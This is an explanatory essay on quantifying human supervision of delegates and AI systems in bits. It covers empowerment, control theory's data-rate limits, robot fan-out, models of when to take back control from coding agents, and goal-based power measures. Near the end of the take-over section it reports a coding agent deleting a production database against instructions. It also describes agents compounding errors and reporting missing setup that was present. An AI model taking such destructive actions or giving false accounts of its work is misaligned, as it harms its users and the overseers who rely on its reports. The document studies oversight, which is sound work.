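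Their explanation is that the standard measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. For such an observer, the rules of chess already determine the best move in every position. Real observers can't work out those moves, so they learn something when a program does. The paper defines "epiplexity" as the structural information that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and argues that computation can increase it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already defined a kind of information that depends on the observer's abilities and can grow with processing, contrary to the data-processing inequality.

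Computation of this kind doesn't give the supervisor more outcomes to choose from. Someone who can have a program learn chess, shogi or Go chooses among three results, or 1.58 bits, no matter how much structure each trained program contains. But the computation can make the supervisor's next choice better informed. For example, an encrypted report may fully determine the original text and still be useless to a supervisor who can't decrypt it. If a delegate decrypts it, the supervisor can act on what it says.

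### What would have happened anyway

The 2022 theorem holds for any reference distribution, but the number of bits depends heavily on which one we choose. If a supervisor presses a button and the default probability of pressing it was 1/2, the press counts as log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the default probability was 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, the same press with the same consequences counts as 40 bits.

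If a supervisor approves 99 plans in every 100, we could use that record as the reference. An approval then counts as 0.014 bits and a rejection as 6.64 bits. The average over all the supervisor's decisions is the 0.08 bits per decision we found earlier. If the reference were a coin toss, an approval and a rejection would each count as 1 bit.

Neither random input nor silence is obviously the right reference. Random input is convenient for a keyboard or a game controller, but an unattended keyboard types nothing. If the reference assigns silence a probability of 1, any keystroke has a probability of 0 and the divergence is infinite. The theorem still holds, but an infinite upper limit is useless. The reference could also be the behaviour of an average person, the previous supervisor or someone who acts on habit, and each would give a different score.

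*Towards Measures of Optimisation* finds the same difficulty with a measure proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. It measures, in bits, how small a fraction of all possible outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved. The second-best of eight outcomes, for instance, scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. When there is a default distribution over outcomes, the default probability of doing at least that well replaces the fraction.

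A reader commenting on the article imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. If we count over all possible worlds, pressing the first scores vastly more than pressing the second, although both are equally easy. The reader concludes that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem", because it requires already knowing how hard each outcome is to reach.

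The 2022 theorem handles the two-button case differently. Its reference distribution must keep everything outside the person the same, so it includes the buttons. If the person would otherwise have pressed either button at random, the best possible world already had a probability of one half, and choosing it counts as 1 bit. The score then reflects how easy the action was, but not how good the result is.

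### A password worth a million bits

The theorem's author also conjectured a limit on how much a person gains by observing the world before acting. Each bit observed would allow at most one additional bit of optimization, this time measured as a channel capacity. The measure works like empowerment, except that the message is the person's goal and the person may see something about the surroundings before acting.

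The conjecture holds in a simple case. Suppose a lamp lights when exactly one of two switches is on. The person controls one switch, and a coin toss sets the other. If the person can't see the second switch, the lamp is on half the time whatever they do, so they have no influence over it. If they can see it, they can turn the lamp on or off as they wish, so one bit of observation adds one bit of control.

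A password defeats the conjecture. Let a channel carry a million-bit message, but only for someone who also enters a random 50-bit password. Any other entry produces zero. Without the password, a guess succeeds with a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, so the capacity is about

1,000,000 × 2⁻⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0000000009 bits,

or roughly a billionth of a bit. With the password, it is a million bits. Fifty bits of observation have therefore bought almost a million bits of control, or about 20,000 each.

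Communication engineers have studied similar cases. In *On Error Exponents of Encoder-Assisted Communication Systems* (2020), a helper sees the noise in a channel and describes it to the sender, but not the receiver, at a limited rate. *The Secrecy Capacity of The Gaussian Wiretap Channel with Rate-Limited Help* (2022) cites proofs that when the noise is Gaussian (follows a bell curve), the capacity rises by exactly the rate of the help, so the conjecture's one-for-one exchange is correct in that case.

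Other systems behave more like the password. *On the Power of Cooperation* (2014) considers two senders who share a channel, and a go-between that sees both messages and passes the senders a little information. For some channels, the gain in total capacity grows faster than any polynomial function of the rate of this help. *On the Capacity Advantage of a Single Bit* (2016) describes a network in which one extra bit, sent only once, increases the network's capacity. A little information can therefore produce large gains without an actual lock, but only in a system with a suitable structure.

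We have good reason not to expect the returns in the password example everywhere, because most of the world isn't locked in this way. The 50 bits count only the password, but the person using it also needs to know that there is a lock, where it is and what lies behind it. Still, people do build safes, bank accounts and launch systems in which the outcome depends on one short code.

The password also does not raise the limit on delegation. Knowing it lets the person's message take effect, but the person still has to supply the message. At 10 bits per second, a million bits would take about 28 hours to send. Because the password was random and unrelated to the person's goal, the outcome can contain no more information about the goal than the person's input did.

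### A different limit on observation

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, prove a result that looks like the failed conjecture. They had first published it in 2000. It concerns a controller that tries to make a system's state more predictable. Let X be the initial state, C the controller's action and X′ the final state. An open-loop controller acts without observing X, and a closed-loop controller observes it first. The entropy that a closed-loop controller can remove has the limit

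H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_open is the most entropy that any open-loop controller could remove from any initial distribution. Each bit of information about the state thus adds at most one bit to the limit.

The proof treats a closed-loop controller as a set of open-loop ones. Once the controller has observed the system and chosen action c, the range of possible states is narrower, with entropy H(X|c), and the controller can remove at most ΔH_open from that entropy. On average, at least H(X|C) − ΔH_open therefore remains. Subtracting this from H(X) gives the limit, because H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information I(X;C).

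"One bit for one bit" is easy to overinterpret. Suppose a computer picks one of the 32 five-digit binary strings at random, and a player then enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs its own string. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. Say the player can see some of the computer's digits, starting from the left, and always copies those and fills in the rest with ones.

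| Digits the player sees | Entropy left in the output | Entropy removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 1 | 4.85 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 2 | 4.64 bits | 0.36 bits |
| 3 | 4.11 bits | 0.89 bits |
| 4 | 2.83 bits | 2.17 bits |
| 5 | 0 bits | 5 bits |

The fifth digit removes 2.83 bits by itself. The limit applies to the total, so this doesn't break it. A player who sees nothing could remove at most 1 bit, by entering 11111 when the computer picks only between 00000 and 11111. With five digits visible, the limit is therefore 1 + 5 = 6 bits, and the player removes 5.

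Touchette and Lloyd's limit is compatible with the password example because the limit applies to reductions in the output's entropy, while the example concerns capacity. Someone who doesn't know the password almost always gets zero as the output, so the output is already nearly certain. Knowing the password and always sending the same message makes the output fully certain, which reduces its entropy very little. But the password also lets the person produce a different output on each occasion, and capacity measures that ability.

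Capacity and entropy can even lead to opposite conclusions. If a person with the password has a new goal every time, the output varies widely and has high entropy because the person is in control. A supervisor who rejects every plan makes the outcome very predictable without steering it towards anything. Capacity is therefore better suited to questions about influence, though low entropy matters when the job is to keep a reactor or an aircraft in a steady state.

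### Many outcomes or large differences

All these results limit a person's range of choice, meaning the number of distinguishable outcomes they can select among. If a delegate responds predictably and can receive only eight different inputs, it can produce at most eight different outcomes in a given situation. Better planning, more knowledge of the world and faster computers can change which eight outcomes are possible, but can't add a ninth. More information about the person, however, counts as further input.

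The formulas contain only probabilities, so they put no limit on how much the results differ. If a switch chooses between two berths for a boat and an engineer rewires it to open or close a dam above a town, the person at the switch still has 1 bit, but the stakes are far higher.

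## How often must a supervisor correct a delegate?

A supervisor often wants to keep one thing steady, such as the temperature of a water tank or the course of a ship, despite disturbances. How much input the supervisor must give depends on how many kinds of disturbance there are, how fast errors grow, and who corrects them. When these conditions are favorable, a few bits a year are enough.

### The law of requisite variety

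W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) treats regulation as a game between a source of disturbances and a regulator. The disturbance determines the row of a table, the regulator then chooses a column based on that row, and the entry where they meet is the outcome.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

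A regulator can always achieve outcome *a* by responding to disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If it loses response γ, it cannot achieve *a* when disturbance 3 occurs.

In this table no letter appears twice in a column, so different disturbances that meet the same response lead to different outcomes. Under that condition, a regulator that wants the same outcome in a new row has to switch to a new column. Once it has used every column, the next row forces a new outcome on it. With nine disturbances and three responses, at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes must therefore occur. Measured in bits, the law of requisite variety is

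V(outcome) ≥ V(disturbance) − V(response),

where V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. Holding the outcome completely steady takes at least as many responses as there are disturbances. A press photographer with twenty subjects at different distances and in different light, for example, needs a camera with at least twenty settings.

The requirement is weaker when different disturbances would have the same effect anyway. If each outcome appears *k* times in a column, the regulator needs log₂ *k* fewer bits. A tortoise's shell makes many different bites and blows equally harmless, so the tortoise need not respond to them individually.

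Ashby also set readers an exercise about a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each with a million bits of possible manoeuvres a day, or 10 million bits in total. Ten signallers each send the general 60 letters a minute, at 2 bits a letter, for eight hours a day, which makes 576,000 bits altogether. The general can dictate 360,000 bits of orders a day. Neither channel comes close to the capacity needed for complete regulation.

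Ashby drew the same conclusion about dictators, arguing that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was "1 man-power, and no more". That may be right as a count of the disturbances one man could counter in person, but it leaves out the stakes of his orders and everything his subordinates regulated on his behalf.

### Choosing a regulator

Ashby proposed dealing with the shortage by regulating in two stages. Suppose the mains voltage in a laboratory fluctuates hundreds of times a second, too fast for the equipment's owner to correct by hand. The owner has a catalogue with three items: a television set, a voltage stabiliser and a frequency changer. Picking the stabiliser takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits, and the stabiliser then keeps the supply steady for years.

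A water bath might need its temperature adjusted up or down 100 times a day. At one bit per correction, its owner supplies 36,500 bits a year. If the owner can instead design a thermostat using 1,000 bits' worth of choices, each bit of design replaces 36.5 bits of correction in the first year and 365 over ten years.

Ashby called two-stage regulation amplification, but compared it to working a crane, where the power for the lift comes from coal and not from the driver's muscles. Similarly, much of the selection in a thermostat comes from whoever designed its parts, and the information about the temperature comes from the water. Two-stage regulation is therefore consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the extra bits are about draughts and cold water, not the owner's wishes.

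The size of the first-stage choice, in bits, depends on the alternatives, just as any measure of this kind depends on its reference distribution. Another exercise in the book is to work out how much design goes into a penny stamp. A stamp made of 15,000 dots, each with ten possible shades, takes nearly 50,000 bits to specify. If the Queen picks it from three finished drawings, she supplies 1.58 bits and the artists supply the rest.

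A good regulator also gives control to whoever sets its target. In the table above, if a supervisor names *a*, *b* or *c* and the regulator obeys, that outcome occurs whatever the disturbance. The supervisor has complete control over which of the three outcomes happens but has supplied only 1.58 bits, while the regulator needs enough responses to deal with the disturbances. A low count of bits is therefore no evidence that a supervisor has lost control. This assumes that the regulator makes no mistakes. If its errors build up, the supervisor has to correct it.

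### The data-rate theorem

Control theory gives an exact minimum for how often. Consider an error that multiplies by a factor *a* at each step, while fresh disturbances add to it and a controller subtracts corrections:

Xₙ₊₁ = aXₙ + Zₙ − Uₙ.

Here X is the error, Z the disturbance and U the correction. Suppose the controller knows only that the error lies within a certain range. After one step that range is *a* times as wide. From a message with M possible options, the controller can at best learn which of M equal parts contains the error, so the remaining range is *a*/M times the old one, plus the new disturbance. The range stays bounded only if M is greater than *a*, so the message must carry more than log₂ *a* bits.

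A system may have several independent patterns of error, called modes, each with its own growth factor λ. Those that shrink by themselves need no correction. Those that grow are unstable, and their requirements add up:

bits per step > Σ log₂ |λ| over the unstable modes.

The data-rate theorem gives the smallest channel capacity above which a controller can stabilise a system, as *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains. Nair and Evans, and Tatikonda and Mitter, published general versions of the theorem in 2004.

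An error that doubles every day has a = 2 and needs more than 1 bit a day. With exactly 1 bit, each day's correction halves the range of possible errors and each day's growth doubles it again, so new disturbances accumulate without limit. Choosing one of three possible corrections each day is enough to keep the error within three times the largest daily disturbance.

Controlling an error that grows by 1 per cent a day takes log₂ 1.01, or about 0.0144, bits a day. That is 1 bit about every 70 days, the time the error takes to double. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) credits Nair and Evans with showing that if an error grows by a factor of *a* at each step, an average of log₂ *a* bits per step is enough when the number of options can vary. The paper's own theorem shows that when the number of options is the same at every step,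 the minimum number is the whole-number part of *a*, plus one. A yes or no each time is therefore enough to control any error that less than doubles between messages.

"Controllable" here means only that the error doesn't grow for ever. Kostina and colleagues give the limit for one-bit corrections as B/(1 − a/2), where B is the largest disturbance between corrections and *a* is the growth over the same period. Applying this to the error that grows by 1 per cent a day gives:

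| Time between one-bit corrections | Limit on the error, in multiples of the largest daily disturbance |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 |
| 30 days | 107 |
| 60 days | 890 |
| 69 days | 15,000 |

A supervisor who corrects at close to the minimum rate keeps errors from growing without limit, but they may still become enormous. Checking every month instead of every ten weeks takes little extra work and makes the limit on error about 140 times smaller.

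Occasional huge disturbances need a different approach because they can push the error outside the range the controller assumes. No fixed set of corrections, however large, can cope with this. Kostina and colleagues analyse a solution that uses most of its bits to indicate the direction of the error, but at regular intervals uses one to check whether the error is still within the assumed range. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and tests larger and larger ranges until one contains the error. A supervisor could sensibly do the same by using some of their contact with a delegate to check whether the job is still what the supervisor thinks it is.

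### Delegates that drift

The theorem is encouraging for supervisors because its minimum depends on how fast errors grow, not on how many actions the delegate takes. An AI system that performs a thousand actions a second may need less correction than a slow clerk, provided that its mistakes don't compound. If they do, even a perfectly informed supervisor fails when the rate of contact is too low.

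The exact numbers carry over less well to delegates, because the theorem concerns linear systems, where a large error behaves like a scaled-up small one. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* stresses that in nonlinear systems, holding the state at a point, keeping it inside a region and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. Delegates are clearly nonlinear. A coding agent may recover by itself from a small misreading of its instructions, but no later correction will help if it has deleted the only copy of a database.

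The supervisor also has to know the growth rate. Suppose they believe that an error grows by 1 per cent a day and send one bit every 69 days, but the true rate is 5 per cent. The error then grows 29-fold between corrections, and each correction can only halve it. In control theory, *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) studies a version of this problem in which the process is only partly known. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) studies one in which growth is unpredictable from step to step, and gives a strategy that still works with a finite number of bits. But both papers start from a mathematical description of the uncertainty, which nobody has for an AI agent's drift from its goal.

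Finally, every bit has to be correct. A correct one-bit message halves the range of possible error, but a correction in the wrong direction can leave the error three times as large as the supervisor believes possible. Later corrections then rely on that false belief. In practice, supervisors often judge the error from the delegate's own report, which may also be wrong.

Even so, the number of bits rarely limits how much a person can supervise, because deciding which bit to send means looking at the process, understanding what has happened and remembering what was supposed to happen. At 10 bits per second for eight hours, a person could in theory supply the minimum for 20 million processes that each drift by 1 per cent a day, but nobody could keep track of that many.

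### How many machines can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers therefore measure supervision in time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use a robot's neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention, as the measure of its autonomy. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it going again. Each robot takes up the fraction

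interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

of the person's attention. The inverse of this fraction, called fan-out, is the number of robots that would keep the person fully occupied. For machines that work unattended for 30 minutes and then need 5 minutes of interaction, fan-out is 35/5 = 7. While one machine works, the supervisor has time to deal with the six others. Doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would raise the number to 13.

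Interaction time is hard to observe directly because much of it is spent thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measure how long each robot stays active and how many robots a person keeps running, then divide the first by the second to work out the interaction effort. If each robot stays active for 20 minutes and a person keeps four running, each must take about 5 minutes of the person's effort. They say the robots provide leverage to the user's attention. Leverage in this sense reflects how much more work gets done, but not how much is at stake in that work.

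Neglect time also depends on how much error the supervisor will tolerate. Suppose an error of 1 centimetre grows by 10 per cent a minute. It reaches 4 centimetres after 14.5 minutes and 8 centimetres after 21.8. If each interaction takes 5 minutes, a supervisor can manage 3.9 machines with a 4-centimetre limit and 5.4 with an 8-centimetre limit. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) developed this idea as "neglect tolerance" in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. The concept links a robot's autonomy and the design of its interface to the time a person can spend on other robots.

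The formula assumes that no two machines need help at once. If work and interaction times instead vary randomly around the same averages of 30 and 5 minutes (with exponential distributions, the usual assumption in queueing theory), machines sometimes have to wait for the supervisor. With seven machines, the wait averages about 8 minutes per request, and an average of 4.9 machines are working unattended at any time, compared with 6 in the ideal case. The supervisor is still idle almost a fifth of the time, because sometimes no machine needs help.

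False alarms also take up the supervisor's attention, but the standard model ignores them, as Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*. If each 35-minute cycle included one false alarm that took 2 minutes to dismiss, the supervisor would spend 7 minutes per machine and could handle five machines instead of seven.

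Experiments suggest that lost awareness limits how much one person can supervise even more than queueing does. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had people supervise several simulated drones and measured how long each drone waited. Drones waited because they were in a queue, because the operator needed time to reorient, or because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed anything. Including all these waits lowered the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67 per cent, mainly because of the unnoticed needs. The prediction still fell by 36 per cent with more automation, when operators only had to handle exceptions.

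Better interfaces can recover some of this capacity. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes a tool for programmers who run several AI coding agents at once. Its design drew on interviews with 14 people, and it helps users plan the work, keep the agents' sessions separate, log and observe what the agents do, and decide which one needs attention. In a controlled study, 16 participants ran more agents, finished more tickets and spent less effort keeping track. But some felt less familiar with the code once the tool did the tracking, and people who knew that an agent needed them didn't always know how to steer it. The tool helped people notice when a correction was needed more than it helped them choose one, so the number of agents per person probably overstates how well they were steering.

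### When to take back control

Fan-out assumes that each machine needs attention at regular intervals. AI agents' errors may come in clusters, and a supervisor can do better by reacting to recent ones. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a log from a coding agent. The agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that a piece of setup was missing, although it had looked at a file containing that setup. Mistakes like these can stay in the agent's working context and cause errors in its next steps.

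Their model represents this with a Hawkes process, in which every incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. In simplified form,

current rate = baseline rate + contributions from past incidents, which fade with time.

Suppose each incident causes an average of half an additional incident. One original incident then leads to an expected total of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If the average rises to three quarters, the expected total doubles to 4, and if it reaches one, the expected total is infinite. As in the data-rate theorem, a modest change in how many further incidents each one causes can greatly change how much supervision a delegate needs.

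Yan and colleagues tested whether real incidents cluster, using records of 163 coding-agent sessions and 950 runs of agents on tasks with conflicting goals. In both sets, models that used the history of incidents predicted new ones better than similar models that ignored it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the test sessions for the coding agents contained just 52 incidents, the labels were provisional, and better prediction doesn't prove that one error caused the next.

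The second part of the work simulates a supervisor who can either direct a project with AI help, checking as much as they like, or leave it to an autonomous AI. Human direction costs more, and each handover adds a cost, but checking makes incidents less likely to spread. The supervisor sets how urgently to switch, and the handover follows after a random delay. A learning algorithm found a policy for this supervisor. In an example run, the urgency of taking over rose after incidents, while quiet periods under human control led to less checking and an earlier return to autonomy.

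This policy scored −93.6 when the AI began in control, compared with −98.1 for never taking over (higher is better). When the human began in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for never delegating. A version without the detailed record of when incidents had happened scored −95.0 when the AI began in control, which was better than never taking over, but −97.2 when the human did, which was worse than never delegating.

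The right amount of human control depended heavily on the delegate's tendency to compound its errors. Starting from AI control, the human's share of the time was 0.9 per cent when this tendency was half its normal strength, 46.4 per cent at normal strength and 73.6 per cent at one and a half times normal. The fixed cost of human control mattered about as much. Raising it from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level cut the human's share from 76.0 to 13.7 per cent.

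These percentages describe an invented project and can't serve as targets for a real one. The model assumes that the supervisor learns of each incident promptly, whereas the drone operators often failed to notice that they were needed. Yan and colleagues expect late detection to let incidents accumulate before a takeover, which could make steady supervision more valuable than waiting for a warning. The model also doesn't cover emergencies that call for an immediate override. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. Yan and colleagues regard limited permissions and separate working environments as the first line of defence against such accidents.

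## Does it help to count attainable goals?

Empowerment includes every difference a person can make, even those nobody wants. An alternative is to list the goals a person might have and estimate how likely they are to attain each one. The result can still be expressed in bits, and a supervisor with a good delegate scores much higher than under empowerment. But someone has to write the list, and the count doesn't reflect how much each goal matters.

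### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure of this kind as an objective for AI systems. Instead of guessing what people want, a system would try to increase their ability to attain whatever they might want. For one person in a given situation, the formula is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ.

The sum runs over every candidate goal g on a list. V(g) is the probability that the person would attain g if they pursued it, and ζ (zeta) is an exponent greater than 1. A goal is an event, such as the boat arriving at a certain port. Their later work calls this quantity individual power.

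We calculate V(g) for all four ports, each time supposing that port is the goal, even if the supervisor wants to reach only one of them today. If the boat would certainly arrive in every case, the values sum to 4 and the supervisor's individual power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In general, a person who can choose among k goals and be sure of attaining the chosen one has log₂ k bits of power.

The exponent ζ gives guaranteed outcomes more weight than gambles. A person who can choose between two guaranteed outcomes has a sum of 1 + 1 = 2, or 1 bit. Suppose someone else can choose between two coin tosses, one leading to A or B and the other to C or D. Whichever of the four outcomes they want, they have an even chance of getting it. Without the exponent, their sum would be 4 × ½ = 2, also 1 bit, but with ζ = 2 it is 4 × (½)² = 1, or 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham want this difference because it gives an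 AI system a reason to reduce uncertainty for people.

They suggest an exponent of 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. If a boat with a broken rudder drifts into each of four ports equally often, the sum is 4 × 1/16 = ¼, which gives a score of −2 bits, while complete control would score +2 bits. A score of zero can mean that the outcome is certain and nobody can change it.

### Allowing for mistakes

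The probabilities depend on how people would really behave, so the measure needs a model of human limitations. In the 2025 version, people sometimes act out of habit and otherwise choose better actions more often than worse ones. They also plan as though the AI system might do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham make this last assumption because it rewards the system for committing itself in advance, for example by labelling its buttons. They don't claim that people are this cautious.

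More options don't always give a person more individual power. Suppose a person is 17 times as likely to pick the option they want as any one of the others, and ζ = 2. With 4 options, they pick the right one 85 per cent of the time and their individual power is 1.53 bits. With 16 options, they are right only 53 per cent of the time, but the wider choice more than makes up for this and their power rises to 2.17 bits. With 64 options, they are right 21 per cent of the time and their power falls back to 1.53 bits. Empowerment would keep rising, from 2 bits to 4 to 6.

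Requests for confirmation can also raise the score. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, a person wants an AI system to do either A or B but gives the wrong answer one time in ten. If the answers don't all match, the process starts again. The measure discounts goals that take longer to attain, here by 1 per cent per exchange. If the system acts on the first order, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89. Asking for confirmation once raises it to 0.964, but asking twice lowers it slightly, to 0.958. An approval step can therefore increase a supervisor's power even though it adds no options.

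A small experiment in the 2025 paper tested whether a simulated robot could learn from this measure. A locked door stood between a simulated person and the square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

### The August 2026 version

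*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) keeps the formula but gives it a firmer basis by deriving it from requirements that a measure of power should meet. For example, the score shouldn't depend on how the goals are labelled, and adding an unattainable goal to the list shouldn't change it. Moving some probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should raise the score. If a person's affairs consist of two unrelated parts, the score should be the sum of the bits from each. Together with a few technical conditions, these requirements determine the formula above, except for the size of the exponent and the choice of unit.

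The list of goals must now cover every possible state of the world, including the present one. This guarantees that at least one goal is already attained, so individual power can't be negative. The model of human behaviour is also now a separate input, so other researchers can substitute a better model without changing the measure. The earlier mixture of habit and imperfect choice appears as an example in an appendix.

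### From attainment to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues worked out how individual power relates to empowerment. The link between them is goal revelation, the mutual information between a person's goal and the path that events then take. It is the number of bits that an observer who watches everything that happens would learn about what the person wanted. Their main result is a chain of bounds:

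floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence exercised ≤ empowerment.

The floor comes from a guessing argument. If people usually attain their goals, an observer can usually guess the goal from the result. When the boat arrives at port B, the observer guesses that the supervisor wanted port B. Suppose there are N equally likely goals, no outcome satisfies two of them, and the guess is wrong with probability e. A result called Fano's inequality then gives

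goal revelation ≥ log₂ N − H(e) − e log₂(N − 1),

where H(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. For four ports that the boat reaches nine times in ten, this comes to 2 − 0.47 − 0.16 = 1.37 bits. Actual revelation may be higher. If failed voyages always end with the boat adrift, and never at the wrong port, it is 1.8 bits. More individual power means a lower limit on wrong guesses, and therefore a higher floor.

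Goal revelation can't exceed the influence exercised, because a goal affects the world only through what the person does. The ordinary data-processing inequality doesn't cover this case, because people also adjust their actions in response to events. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore use directed information, which counts only how a person's actions so far affect the next state. Directed information can exceed goal revelation if the person acts partly at random. A pilot who tosses a coin to decide which side of an island to pass adds one bit of influence over the boat's track, but that bit doesn't reveal which port they want to reach. The two quantities are equal for someone who pursues each goal by a fixed method.

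Empowerment comes last because it is the maximum over all possible ways of acting, and a person's real behaviour is only one of them.

Individual power can be greater than empowerment, because the chain only requires that the floor be no greater than empowerment. The two-way switch that fails one time in ten provides 0.53 bits of empowerment, but its user's individual power is log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits with an exponent of 1, or 0.70 bits with an exponent of 2. With an exponent of 1, the floor is exactly 0.53 bits.

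### Switches, goals and mixed-up labels

A person can have high empowerment without being able to attain any goals. In the case described earlier, a robot can connect a person's controls for three steps either to seven irrelevant switches, which provide 9 bits of empowerment, or to four goals, which provide 3.70 bits. The person can attain all four goals with the goal controls but none with the switches.

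The gap grows with time. Over 100 steps, the switches would provide 300 bits, while the goal controls would provide only 8.6. Using the switches to tell the robot which goal the person wants would not help, because communicating one of four goals takes only 2 bits and the other 298 would still be useless.

High goal revelation isn't enough either. Suppose someone rewires the four goal controls so that each leads to a goal other than the one on its label, and the person using them still trusts the labels. An observer who knows how the controls were rewired can tell from each result exactly what the person wanted, even though the person never gets it.

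| What the controls do | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip seven irrelevant switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | −∞ |
| Lead to the four goals as labelled | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Lead to the wrong goals | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | −∞ |

(The score is minus infinity when the sum is zero, because these goals don't cover the starting position, as the August 2026 version would require.)

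Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also give a noisy version with two goals. When the labels are right, the person attains the intended goal 90 per cent of the time, goal revelation is 0.9 bits and the floor is 0.53 bits. After someone swaps the controls, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds and the floor drops to zero. Any measure that stays the same when the goals are swapped will miss this failure.

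A person who discovered the swap could press the other button and regain their individual power without any repair to the machine. The measure therefore depends on both the controls and what people know about them. This is an advantage for supervisory control, where a person may have a full set of working options but be mistaken about what each one does.

### Agreement in random situations

These cases are deliberately extreme. To compare the measures in less contrived cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 states, 50 in each of 1,000 random environments. In each state, a person chose one of eight actions, and each action led to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Every outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve their goal.

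The chain held in every state, with averages of 0.585 bits for empowerment, 0.497 for goal revelation and 0.274 for the floor. An observer who knew nothing would start with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal, so most of it remained. Random outcomes accounted for 1.69 bits of the remainder, and another 0.14 bits were left because two goals sometimes required the same action.

The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8 per cent of environments, and the state with the highest floor did in 41.8 per cent. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2 per cent of the time, so the agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they compare it to a coin flip. On average, the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

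The paper acknowledges that its simulation favoured agreement between the measures because it contained no irrelevant switches or mixed-up labels. Agreement also fell as the number of goals and actions grew. Real workplaces have far more than eight actions, and most of the details a person could change there have nothing to do with their goals, so the measures would probably disagree more often in practice.

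### A floor from interaction logs

Individual power involves goals that people might have had but didn't, and no record of real behaviour contains those. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derived another floor under goal revelation, which needs only two numbers from the logs of a system in use. P is the share of jobs in which people got what they were trying to get. Q is the average share of all the goals on the list that a job's result happens to satisfy, whether anyone wanted them or not. If all the goals are equally common, then

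goal revelation ≥ P log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − Q)).

This is the divergence between the success rate when people pursue a goal and the success rate by chance. Unlike the earlier floor, it allows one outcome to satisfy several goals.

Suppose an AI coding agent handles 16 kinds of request, and the average result satisfies two of them, so Q is 1/8. If users get what they asked for 80 per cent of the time, the floor is 1.72 bits. If success falls to 50 per cent, the floor drops to 0.60 bits. If the agent instead produced sprawling results that always satisfied half the list, and users still succeeded 80 per cent of the time, the floor would be only 0.28 bits, because a result that satisfies so many requests depends little on which one the user made.

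Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using the floor to track whether people are gradually losing power to a deployed system. They argue that it should serve only as a monitor, because rewarding a system for a good reading would corrupt the reading. Anyone using the floor also needs to check that P is greater than Q. An agent that never did what people asked would still have a floor of 0.19 bits in this example, because consistent failure also reveals something about the goal.

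Labelling the logs is harder, because somebody has to record what each user wanted, and a request is imperfect evidence of that. People may also stop asking for things that a system does badly. The success rate would then improve even though they attempted fewer kinds of things, so the floor could rise while their power fell.

### What a good delegate adds

Counting attainable goals puts the supervisor ahead of the pilot. When every track counted as an outcome, the pilot had up to 5,400 times as many bits of empowerment as the supervisor. If the four ports are the only goals, a pilot who reaches the intended port 70 per cent of the time has log₂(4 × 0.49) = 0.97 bits of individual power, while a supervisor whose autopilot succeeds 99 per cent of the time has 1.97 bits.

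Delegates can also increase the number of goals a person can attain. Someone who can reliably do eight things alone scores 3 bits. With a delegate that carries out any of 1,000 different requests 99 per cent of the time, they score 9.94 bits. If the delegate succeeds only half the time, the score is 7.97 bits, the same as for 250 goals they are certain to achieve.

The limits on delegation still apply. If no outcome satisfies two goals, a person who can send only one of k instructions has at most log₂ k bits of individual power. For any one instruction, the probabilities of achieving the different goals add up to at most 1, so across all k instructions they add up to at most k. The sum in the formula can't exceed this total. A good delegate brings the supervisor closer to the limit, and a delegate that understands more kinds of instruction raises the limit by increasing k.

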